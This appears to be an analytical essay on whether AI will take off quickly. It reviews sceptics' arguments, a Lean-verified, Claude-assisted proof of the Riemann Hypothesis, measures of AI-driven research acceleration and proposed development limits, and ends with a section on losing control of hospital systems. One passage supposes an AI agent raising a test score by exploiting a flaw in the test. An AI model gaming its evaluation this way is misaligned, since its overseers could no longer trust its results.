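With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being entirely correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them.

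The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much depends on that second assumption. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on it with Claude, released it on 20 November 2026 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who "Debunked" The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* (Singal, 2026) recounts that the organisations that maintain Lean and its library of proofs declared "full confidence" in it. Lean rejects invalid steps, so whoever is writing the proof can try again. If errors had gone uncorrected and each line had carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of one, the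 whole proof would have had about 1 chance in 24 million of being right.

Errors may still accumulate where no such check exists. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks people mistake good test results for general intelligence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, responds to an essay in *Nature* that claimed AI had already reached the human level. They point out that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They think some people have weakened that definition, and that models produce an increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation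 of intelligence. In a keynote at the Royal Society in October 2025, Marcus said that scaling laws, the regular gains developers get from more data and computing, are only "empirical observations". R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he thinks the trend has already begun to fade.

Marcus is right that a trend can end. Alexander agrees that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling at any particular point, including just below the human level. The model also can't have memorised the Riemann proof, because nobody had published one. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reprints Alpöge's account that he guided the work to the right starting point and Claude then "far outpaced" him. But Understanding AI says such ability may extend little beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model could prove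 the hardest theorems yet struggle to plan a wedding.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replies that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including making better AI. If he is right, today's models could help build a successor with general intelligence even if, as Marcus argues, they lack it themselves.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

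Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, rejects the comparison between human and machine intelligence. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he calls intelligence a subjective judgment, like "beauty" or "virtue". He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed in 1983 that people have several intelligences, such as linguistic, musical and spatial. Kaplan adds that passing the bar exam does not make a machine a competent lawyer, because lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. However, Mounk notes in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that Kaplan has at times argued that something like AGI may already exist.

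Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, and we don't notice most of what we cannot do. We call the chess champion Magnus Carlsen brilliant, for example, but it is not hard to write a program that easily beats him. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. A system with limited resources should therefore do better if it specialises, as AlphaFold did in predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them.

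Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of this argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

That is true, but a superintelligence would only have to greatly exceed people at what people do, not solve all possible problems. If humans are as limited as Goldfeder and colleagues say, there is plenty of room to exceed them. A collection of specialist systems could meet that definition if a program passed each task to the right one, and the paper notes that some of today's models already work this way internally. The paper proposes that the field aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is AI that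 can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do. Such a system would come close to what Bostrom calls superintelligence. The paper makes a good case against the word "general" but gives little reason to think that superhuman AI is far away.

AI's uneven skills are not much comfort either. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* points out that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than people and rabbits distinguish sounds better, yet humans dominate both. The essay calls today's AI superintelligent because it can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, but grants that AI may never be much better than thoughtful people at judgment. Even so, an agent superb at finding flaws in a hospital's software but poor at judging when to stop would be a greater threat than one mediocre at both.

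### Sixty years without an explosion

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), a management scholar at the University of Tunis, points out that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. He says that experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that human researchers conceived every major advance in model design from 2023 to 2025. He also reports that annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 over roughly the same period.

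The MMLU figures are weak evidence of diminishing returns because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. A model that rises from 50 to 66.1 per cent makes about a third fewer mistakes, and so does one that rises from 90 to 93.6. El Louadi's graph of steady progress has a more basic flaw, because it plots calculated rather than measured performance. He took the growth in training computing and used a known scaling law to calculate the improvement it should bring, so the graph could not have shown an acceleration caused by AI's own research.

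He concludes that so long an absence should make people more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future. How much more depends on whether an explosion could have happened in those years. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance to the idea that an explosion will follow once AI can do AI research. For most of the sixty years no AI could do so, and both believers and doubters would have expected nothing to happen, which leaves the estimate at 50 per cent. If AI did enough research from 2023 to 2025 that a believer would have seen a 10 per cent chance of an explosion in that time, the estimate falls only slightly:

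(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

The 10 per cent figure is invented, and a higher one would reduce the estimate further. The absence would become strong evidence if AI did most of the research for several years and progress still did not speed up. El Louadi's record ends in November 2025, before the acceleration that Amodei says began around the summer of 2026. The sixty years it covers are better evidence that building an AI researcher is hard, since Good expected his machine before 2000.

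Kaplan argues in Persuasion that self-improvement must level off even if it starts. He imagines a web browser that takes ten seconds to fetch a page, then one second, then a tenth of a second. No programmer can make it deliver the page before the user asks. That limit is real, but the browser in his example becomes a hundred times faster before reaching it.

El Louadi also thinks that talk of superintelligence distracts the public from the power a few companies are gaining over computing and personal data. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* similarly objects that the industry has set the terms of the debate. Even if both are right about who benefits from such talk, it could still be true.

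### How slowly institutions change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species. They mean "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

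Their prediction relies on a distinction between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the paper, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of an invention and the AI code editor as a product built on it. Individuals who use AI to make simple apps are early adopters, and organisations change how they work only later. Tests of a model's abilities are therefore weak evidence of whether products based on it are useful. In a longer example reproduced by the technology publisher O'Reilly, developers may one day generate software on the spot for a single team or person, which would change what business software is. The speaker expects this to take decades and says it has "little to do with the rate of AI capability improvement".

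In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Interest in their view had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. They found this strange, writing that one product should not change anyone's mind about where AI is heading. This position is consistent, but it also means that an unexpectedly good model would not count against their view.

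The main weakness of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, as a reply to fears of a fast take-off, is that AI could improve itself before most institutions have adopted it. Even if hospitals and law firms took thirty years to reorganise their work around AI, a few AI companies could use each new model in their own research as soon as they had trained it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence is the right thing to measure, and prefer to ask how much power AI gives people over their surroundings. Even so, the future they foresee may be stranger than the word "normal" suggests. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan imagined AI systems to which chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions.

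Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their warning that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters "much worse" if AI turns out to be normal, because the likely harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of shock. Some of that work is worth doing on either view. For example, a hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is safer whether a superintelligence or an ordinary fault such as a burst pipe causes the failure.

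### The record of sceptical predictions

Sceptics have done worst when they took a model's current mistakes as a sign of lasting limits. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson (2022) recalls e-mails in which Marcus, Pinker and others were more impressed by the mistakes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, than by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that such models could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, while Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem. In 2023 Pinker observed that the models of the day could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Raj reports that by December 2024 OpenAI's o3 was solving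 the hardest problems in a leading American school mathematics competition.

Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reports that he still thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction, and that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained AI agents more seriously. Alexander chose his examples to embarrass an opponent, and enthusiasts have been wrong too. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus traces Musk's announcements of the singularity back to 2017. The singularity is a loosely defined moment at which technology escapes human control or understanding. Forecasters, not just sceptics, have also underestimated AI. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the Riemann proof they still expected one in 2035.

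Other sceptical claims have held up so far. On 22 November 2026, after Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that nobody had yet built a car with level-5 autonomy, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes him as saying that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Neither objection shows that a level-5 car exists. But most definitions of superintelligence concern intellectual work, so an AI could meet them without being able to drive. El Louadi's claim that no intelligence explosion has occurred also stands, and Chan and colleagues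 agreed with it in September 2026.

Some of the best-known sceptical claims are too vague for any result to refute. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not name a task that a statistical approximation of intelligence could never perform. The label "normal technology" is broad enough to include even electricity, and a forecast of change over decades can't be proved wrong for many years. LeCun calls language models a "dead end" but doesn't say how much a developer may add to one before it becomes something else. If a model with lasting memory and training on video reached the human level, he could say it was no longer the kind of system he meant. His remark about driving is more useful, because anyone will be able to tell when it stops being true.

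## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies use AI in their own research, but people disagree about whether this has made AI progress faster. Amodei says it has been doing so since about the summer of 2026, and in November METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. In September, Chan and colleagues thought the productivity gains were still too small to make progress accelerate without more researchers or chips.

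These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a single doubling of the pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. Telling the two apart requires measuring progress over several rounds of improvement and separating AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff.

Time horizons are easy to understand, but a test can't measure them beyond the length of its longest tasks. If those tasks take a skilled person two working days and a model completes nearly all of them, its time horizon is at least two days, but the test can't show whether it is three days or three months. Testers then need longer tasks, and skilled people have to do them first to establish how long they take. This makes it harder to keep measurements current when models are improving quickly.

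An index that combines many tests, such as Epoch AI's, can keep rising after models have mastered the older tests. But it measures how good the models are, not why they improved. If a company triples its spending on chips in the same year that it starts using AI for half its programming, the index can't show which change made its models better.

Companies can also track what share of their research AI does. That share is a poor measure of how much faster the research goes, because the rest of the work still takes people as long as before. People may also have to check the AI's work, and some of that work may be extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

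Because the measures leave so much uncertain, many people have based their conclusions on one achievement, the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026.

### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers thin out along the number line. About 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8 per cent of those up to a million, as Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* notes. Mathematicians write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, and have a formula, li(x), that estimates it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that certain zeros of a related function, the zeta function, all lie on one line. This is equivalent to a strict limit on the formula's error for every x from 2,657 upwards:

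|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln(x) / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion. The limit on the error there is about 1.1 million, and the actual error is only about 38,000. Computers had checked many such cases before, but a proof has to cover every x.

The timeline in Alpöge's four-page note begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a stepping stone to the full result. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the breakthrough came on 15 November, and a day later he and Claude had a proof of a more general version. The work took about six weeks. Even so, Jonathan Keating of Oxford, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, called the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

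Alpöge chose the approach. He wanted to combine two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. The argument was modelled on Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis in which things like polynomials replace whole numbers. That proof uses a function with repeated zeros, which are easy to define for polynomials because one can differentiate polynomials, but not whole numbers.

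Part of Claude's contribution was a way around this obstacle. thezvi reprints Alpöge's example, which uses theta lifts, a way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero, and Claude suggested chaining √X of them together for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge conceded in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

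Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The comparison seems fair. The proof shows what an expert can do with an unreleased version of Claude and a lot of computing, but not that the model would have found the approach by itself.

OpenAI's claimed solution of another famous problem in September involved less human direction. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, writes that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, while a few mathematicians coordinated the process without acting as experts on its content. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work, and the estimated cost was at least $10 million. But people had supplied much of the direction in advance. The European Mathematical Society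 (2026) points out that the solution follows a strategy close to one that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested.

### How mathematicians checked the proof

Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files, written in the proof-checking language Lean, rather than an ordinary paper. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that nobody had independently verified the proof. This was true at the time but out of date a day later.

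Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations jointly certified on 21 November that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. They were the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main mathematics library.

Lean confirms only that the code proves whatever statement someone has written at the top of the file, so a proof of the wrong statement would also pass. The target here was the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced this definition for the library, well before Alpöge and Claude began. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that the theorem in the new code matched the Mathlib definition.

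unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that the code's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This is evidence against another possible flaw, that the code assumed what it was supposed to prove.

A bug in the checker is still possible, but Lean's design limits the risk (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). A small program called the kernel checks every proof, so mathematicians have to trust the kernel but not the person or AI model that wrote the proof. Programmers have also written independent versions of the kernel in other languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. One of these, nanoda, accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. Another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and its developers have a formal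 proof that it cannot accept an incorrect argument. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

By any ordinary standard, the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. No completed check of the proof had found an error by 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). A few additional checks were still running, including one in which Lean's own kernel was rechecking the exported proof.

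The joint certification covers the classical hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider families about which mathematicians have similar conjectures. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to some of those wider families. The extension's code assumes three outside results, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* explains that someone still has to confirm that the code states them correctly.

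The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but it normally requires that the solution appear in a suitable publication, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, says these rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided whether to pay. The delay is not evidence against the proof.

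### What people do not yet understand

Mathematicians want to know why the hypothesis is true, and they can't learn that from a Lean certificate. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medalist, said he was "super excited" but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand himself.

Press reports exaggerated how hard the proof is to read, partly because Alpöge had claimed that a readable version would take 250,000 pages. On 23 November he admitted that this figure was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him describing the code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

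Even that figure is a poor measure of the argument itself. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published two shorter versions that prove the same results. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives their lengths as about 300,000 lines for the more readable version and 76,000 for the more compact one. The compact version is less than 0.5% as long as the original. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking it the next day and found no errors.

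Rubinstein has also begun to explain the ideas, with help from several AI models. His account sets out the basic argument in 15 steps and connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, from other parts of mathematics. A central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but can't be large themselves. (The simplest such conflict is that no positive whole number below 100 is divisible by 128.) His draft of 22 November was 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Other people have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, largely written by AI, and nobody has yet reviewed either in full.

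The gap between checking and understanding may therefore close within months. In the meantime, people have had a result that they could trust without being able to explain it. They could trust it because Lean could check it, and few other fields have a comparable tool.

### From a proof to automated AI research

In his essay, Wang argues from the proof that AI can now automate AI research. According to Business Today's account of his argument, OpenAI's o3 began to excel in December 2024 at a school mathematics competition whose hardest problems require more raw intelligence than everyday engineering or programming. AI still could not do those jobs well because it lacked specialist knowledge and the ability to act as an agent. Developers supplied most of that over the next two years, and AI came close to solving coding. Wang reasons that the Riemann Hypothesis was harder than the hardest problems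 in nearly every other field. AI research is easier than that, so models must be intelligent enough to do it, and only know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation remain.

The argument has good historical support, since people who saw o3's results and said that mathematics puzzles had nothing to do with programming turned out to be wrong. But the same history suggests a delay. By Wang's account, models took about two years to go from being clever enough for everyday programming to being able to do nearly all of it. A similar delay would put automated AI research near the end of 2028. The delay could be shorter, since models can now help supply what is missing, or longer, if experiments are harder to supply than programming knowledge was.

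His argument also holds only if difficulty is a single scale, so that a system able to solve the hardest problems can solve all the easier ones. The Riemann Hypothesis may have been hard for people partly because its proof draws on more specialist fields than one person can master. Keating said the earlier quasi-Riemann proof combined ideas people had "toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. A model trained on the whole literature has a particular advantage in combining ideas this way, but that advantage is smaller when the answer isn't in any literature and someone has to run an experiment to find it.

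Proving a conjecture also differs from inventing a framework. Riemann had stated the problem 167 years earlier, and each attempt either proved it or did not. Much of the best research, in AI and in other fields, consists of finding the right question, or a new way of describing a subject that makes old questions easy. The inventors of today's AI methods did not start with a precise statement to prove.

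This objection is partly right, but the line between the two activities is blurred. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like this one because they expect the solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields (quoted in Understanding AI). Keating's first impression was that the new proof, unlike the quasi-Riemann one, used completely different ideas. If that holds up, Claude helped with invention as well as search. Much of an AI company's research also doesn't need a new framework. It consists of well-defined problems, such as making a training program use less computing power, and these resemble mathematical optimisation.

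### Quick checks and slow experiments

The most important difference between mathematics and AI research is how researchers find out whether an idea works. A model writing a proof can make thousands of mistakes because Lean rejects each one quickly. Con-leche could check the entire Riemann proof a thousand times in about 54 hours, whereas a thousand three-month training runs, done one after another, would take 250 years.

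AI researchers avoid most of this cost by testing ideas on small models first. But small experiments give less certain answers than Lean does. Suppose a new training method raises a test score by one point, while repeated runs of the same method typically differ from their average by one point because of chance (a standard deviation of 1). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a researcher needs about 16 runs of each method:

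2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/1)² ≈ 16

If the method raises the score by only half a point, the number is 63. Even then, the result may not carry over to a full-sized model, and the test score may not measure what the researcher cares about. The Riemann proof had a fixed target that other people had written down, but an AI agent that designs its own experiments could raise the score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

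OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly called the study of deep learning, the method behind today's models, "largely an experimental science" in an essay OpenAI published in September. If he is right, "experimentation" is a large item on Wang's list of what remains. Wang could answer that these experiments at least run on computers. But their speed still depends on chips and on the length of training runs (Ord's generation time), and even great mathematical ability does not remove those limits.

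### What the surprise shows

Most people did not expect the proof so soon. Tao had suggested 35 days before it appeared that the hypothesis might be settled in about 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, had given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year. thezvi also reports that Claude estimated a 0.05 per cent chance for a 40-day window.

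A surprise is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research only if such a speed-up made the event more likely. Suppose someone thought there was a 30 per cent chance that it was already happening. In that case they would have given the proof a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, and otherwise 5 per cent. After the proof, the 30 per cent becomes:

(0.3 × 0.10) / (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.46

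These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that the odds can stay close to even after a very surprising event. If someone thinks that more chips and more training on checkable problems explain the progress in mathematics just as well as AI speeding up AI research does, that progress should not change their estimate.

The six months before the proof are perhaps more informative than the proof. In May an OpenAI model solved a fairly well-known problem in geometry, which was a first for a language model. Navier–Stokes followed in September, hundreds of results in October and the Riemann Hypothesis in November. But companies were also spending tens of millions of dollars on computing for such work, according to a BBC report cited in Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani*. The sequence shows rapid progress in mathematics, but not how much of it AI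 caused.

### Pachocki's proposed limits

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Pachocki published a proposal for common limits on AI development. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, developers would promise not to cross these limits until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". Hindustan Times described the proposal as a call for an "industry-wide cap on AI development", which is reasonable if "cap" means a conditional limit. Pachocki did not ask companies to stop training models now, and he did not say where the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

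The proposal goes further than what he wrote in September. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, he said then that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer, and that he wanted voluntary slowdowns to become more common. Altman endorsed the November proposal. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* adds that he wants the leading companies to agree on how to evaluate such models and how to challenge each other's safety arguments.

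Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The "cap" would be a floor, because better models have lower perplexity.

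Perplexity has an advantage over most tests, which cannot measure further improvement once a model scores 100 per cent. The Geek's *OpenAI предложила ограничить мощность будущих нейросетей ради безопасности* gives another reason for using it. OpenAI's models began to improve greatly at mathematics and cybersecurity once they reached a certain quality of training, and the developers had not known in advance which abilities would appear. A limit on perplexity could take effect before anyone discovered a new ability.

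Comparing companies on this measure would require a common text that none of their models had seen in training. It would also require a common unit, such as perplexity per byte, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Even then, the measure could miss some progress, because a company could make a model much more capable by giving it better tools or training it by trial and error, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. This is presumably why Pachocki also refers to "other measurements."

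He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. Two months earlier, Amodei had said this was already happening across the industry. The two men may mean different amounts of acceleration, or their companies may be at different stages. Outsiders can't tell which, because neither man has published measurements that would allow a comparison.

### Observations that would favour each position

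Standard measurements of perplexity could help to settle the question as well as to enforce a limit. If independent evaluators knew how much computing each company needed to train a model to a given perplexity, they could track the efficiency of AI software from month to month. In the example based on Chan and colleagues' figures, in which AI does all the research, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months and the next two take about 3.4 and 2.6. The three take 10.5 months, compared with 13.5 at a steady pace. A three-month gap is large enough to measure with good data, but small enough that a company could mistakenly see one in its own figures.

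A sustained acceleration of this kind would be strong evidence for a fast take-off, unless spending on research computing had risen fast enough to explain it. The evidence would be stronger if agents chose their own research questions and outside teams confirmed that the resulting methods worked in full-sized models. Shorter intervals between generations of models would also be evidence, but only if each generation brought as large an improvement as before.

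The case for slower progress would be stronger if AI did most of the research at a leading company for a year or more and the pace of research still rose only as fast as the company's supply of chips. It would also be stronger if the pace jumped once, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it may have, and then stayed level through several new models.

People who think today's methods lack something essential should instead expect models to keep producing spectacular results wherever a computer can check the answer, but to improve much less at research that depends on slow experiments or on choosing a good question. They should also expect that experts will still have to point the models in the right direction, as Alpöge did.

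Some of the most eye-catching news, such as another famous proof or a company's announcement that AI now writes nearly all of its code, would be compatible with all of these positions and favour none of them.

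## How control of medical records and health services could be lost

People control a health service by deciding who may read patients' records, who may change them and who makes decisions about care, and by being able to stop the computer systems and restore them afterwards. A hospital can lose one of these kinds of control and keep the rest. If thieves copy its records, for instance, doctors can still treat patients using the originals.

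### Reading, changing, deciding and stopping

It is hard to control who reads medical records because so many people need access for their work. Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance, welfare payments and child support, holds data on about 27.5 million people. The Australian National Audit Office reported 6,042 privacy incidents there in three financial years, though only some will have involved health data. The audit office had also found weaknesses in how the agency controlled user access, which the agency was not correcting as fast as the risks were growing.

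Nobody can take back a record once someone has copied it. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish case in which a hacker obtained psychotherapy notes and blackmailed the patients. The blackmail contributed to one patient's suicide.

An unauthorised change to a medical record can be more dangerous than a theft, because doctors may act on it. *Third-Party Access Cybersecurity Threats and Precautions* warns that criminals who get treatment with someone else's insurance details can leave the victim with an inaccurate record. When a records system is down, staff know that information is missing and can ask the patient about allergies, but a false entry gives them no sign that they need to check.

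Backups only partly protect against tampering with medical records. Suppose a hospital makes 50,000 entries a day and discovers that someone began altering records 30 days ago. If it restores the last clean backup, it loses 1.5 million entries, nearly all of them genuine. If it keeps them, staff have to find the false ones.

Insurers and pharmacies, as well as doctors, affect whether a patient gets treatment. An American insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment it hasn't approved in advance, and a pharmacy might not dispense a drug if it can't confirm the prescription. Whoever controls the systems used for these approvals and confirmations can prevent a treatment without changing the patient's record. An AI system can also gain most of the practical power to decide if a doctor approves whatever it recommends, even though the doctor keeps the legal authority.

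The power to shut down a system is useful only if the health service can run without it until staff restore it. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, hospitals that switch to emergency procedures after a cyberattack use them for more than 24 days on average, at an average cost of $10 million.

### How one failure spreads

A patient who arrives at a hospital with chest pain depends on a chain of computer systems. The doctor logs in, and an identity system confirms that she may open the record. She orders a blood test, and the laboratory, which another company may run, sends the result to the record electronically. When she prescribes a drug, the pharmacy system checks the dose and the patient's known allergies. In the United States, a clearing house then passes the claim to an insurer and the payment back to the hospital. A fault in the identity system is especially serious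 because it can lock staff out of all the others.

Hospitals depend on computers in some ways that are easy to overlook. A ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's data and demand money to unlock it, hit the hospital in the French town of Dax. Straw and colleagues report that staff had to cancel operations because they could no longer trace which surgical instruments they had sterilised. In other attacks, staff lost the use of pagers, electronic door locks and the networked fridges that hold blood.

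A cyberattack on one hospital also affects others nearby. *Empowering the nursing workforce for cyber-resilience* explains that losing pharmacy, laboratory and imaging systems forces a hospital to send patients elsewhere, which spreads the disruption across the region. Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near one that was under attack. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 per cent to 4.5 per cent. The study may rest on very few cases, since one such survivor among 22 patients would give the second figure.

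### The attack on Change Healthcare

Two cyberattacks in 2024 show what happens when a health service loses a supplier. Change Healthcare, an American clearing house, handles 15 billion transactions a year, including prescriptions, insurance approvals and payments. One in three patient records passes through its systems in some form, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*.

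On 21 February 2024, criminals encrypted the systems of Change Healthcare, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group. Andrew Witty, then head of UnitedHealth, told a Senate committee that they had first gained access nine days earlier (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024). UnitedHealth did not know how they had got in, so it immediately cut the connections to Change's data centres. Witty said this kept the attack from spreading to other companies but was extremely disruptive. UnitedHealth could still shut the system down, but doing so left pharmacies and hospitals without it.

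Doctors could still read their own hospitals' records and choose treatments, but many could not get those treatments approved or paid for. In the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey* (2024), which nearly 1,000 hospitals answered in March, 74 per cent reported a direct effect on patient care. Nearly 40 per cent said patients were having difficulty getting care because insurers' approvals were late. Most hospitals had found workarounds for the outage, but 81 per cent called them only somewhat successful and 11 per cent said they had failed. Two thirds said it was difficult to switch to another clearing house. The association represents hospitals, and the worst-affected ones may have been the most likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

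Recovery took very different lengths of time for different services:

| Date | What had recovered |
|---|---|
| 7 March 2024 | 99 per cent of pharmacies could process claims again, 15 days after the attack |
| Late April 2024 | Most of Change's systems were running |
| 1 May 2024 | Change's payment processing had reached about 86 per cent of its earlier level |
| 31 July 2025 | Change gave its latest count of the people affected, about 192.7 million |

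The last date comes from the US health department's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*. Change's first report, in July 2024, put the number at 500, the minimum for a public listing, because it was still counting. The company took more than 17 months to work out how many people's data the criminals might have seen. Witty had testified that there was no evidence so far that they had taken doctors' charts or full medical histories. He had also decided to pay a ransom, but paying can't restore control over who reads stolen data, because nobody can prove that a thief has deleted every copy.

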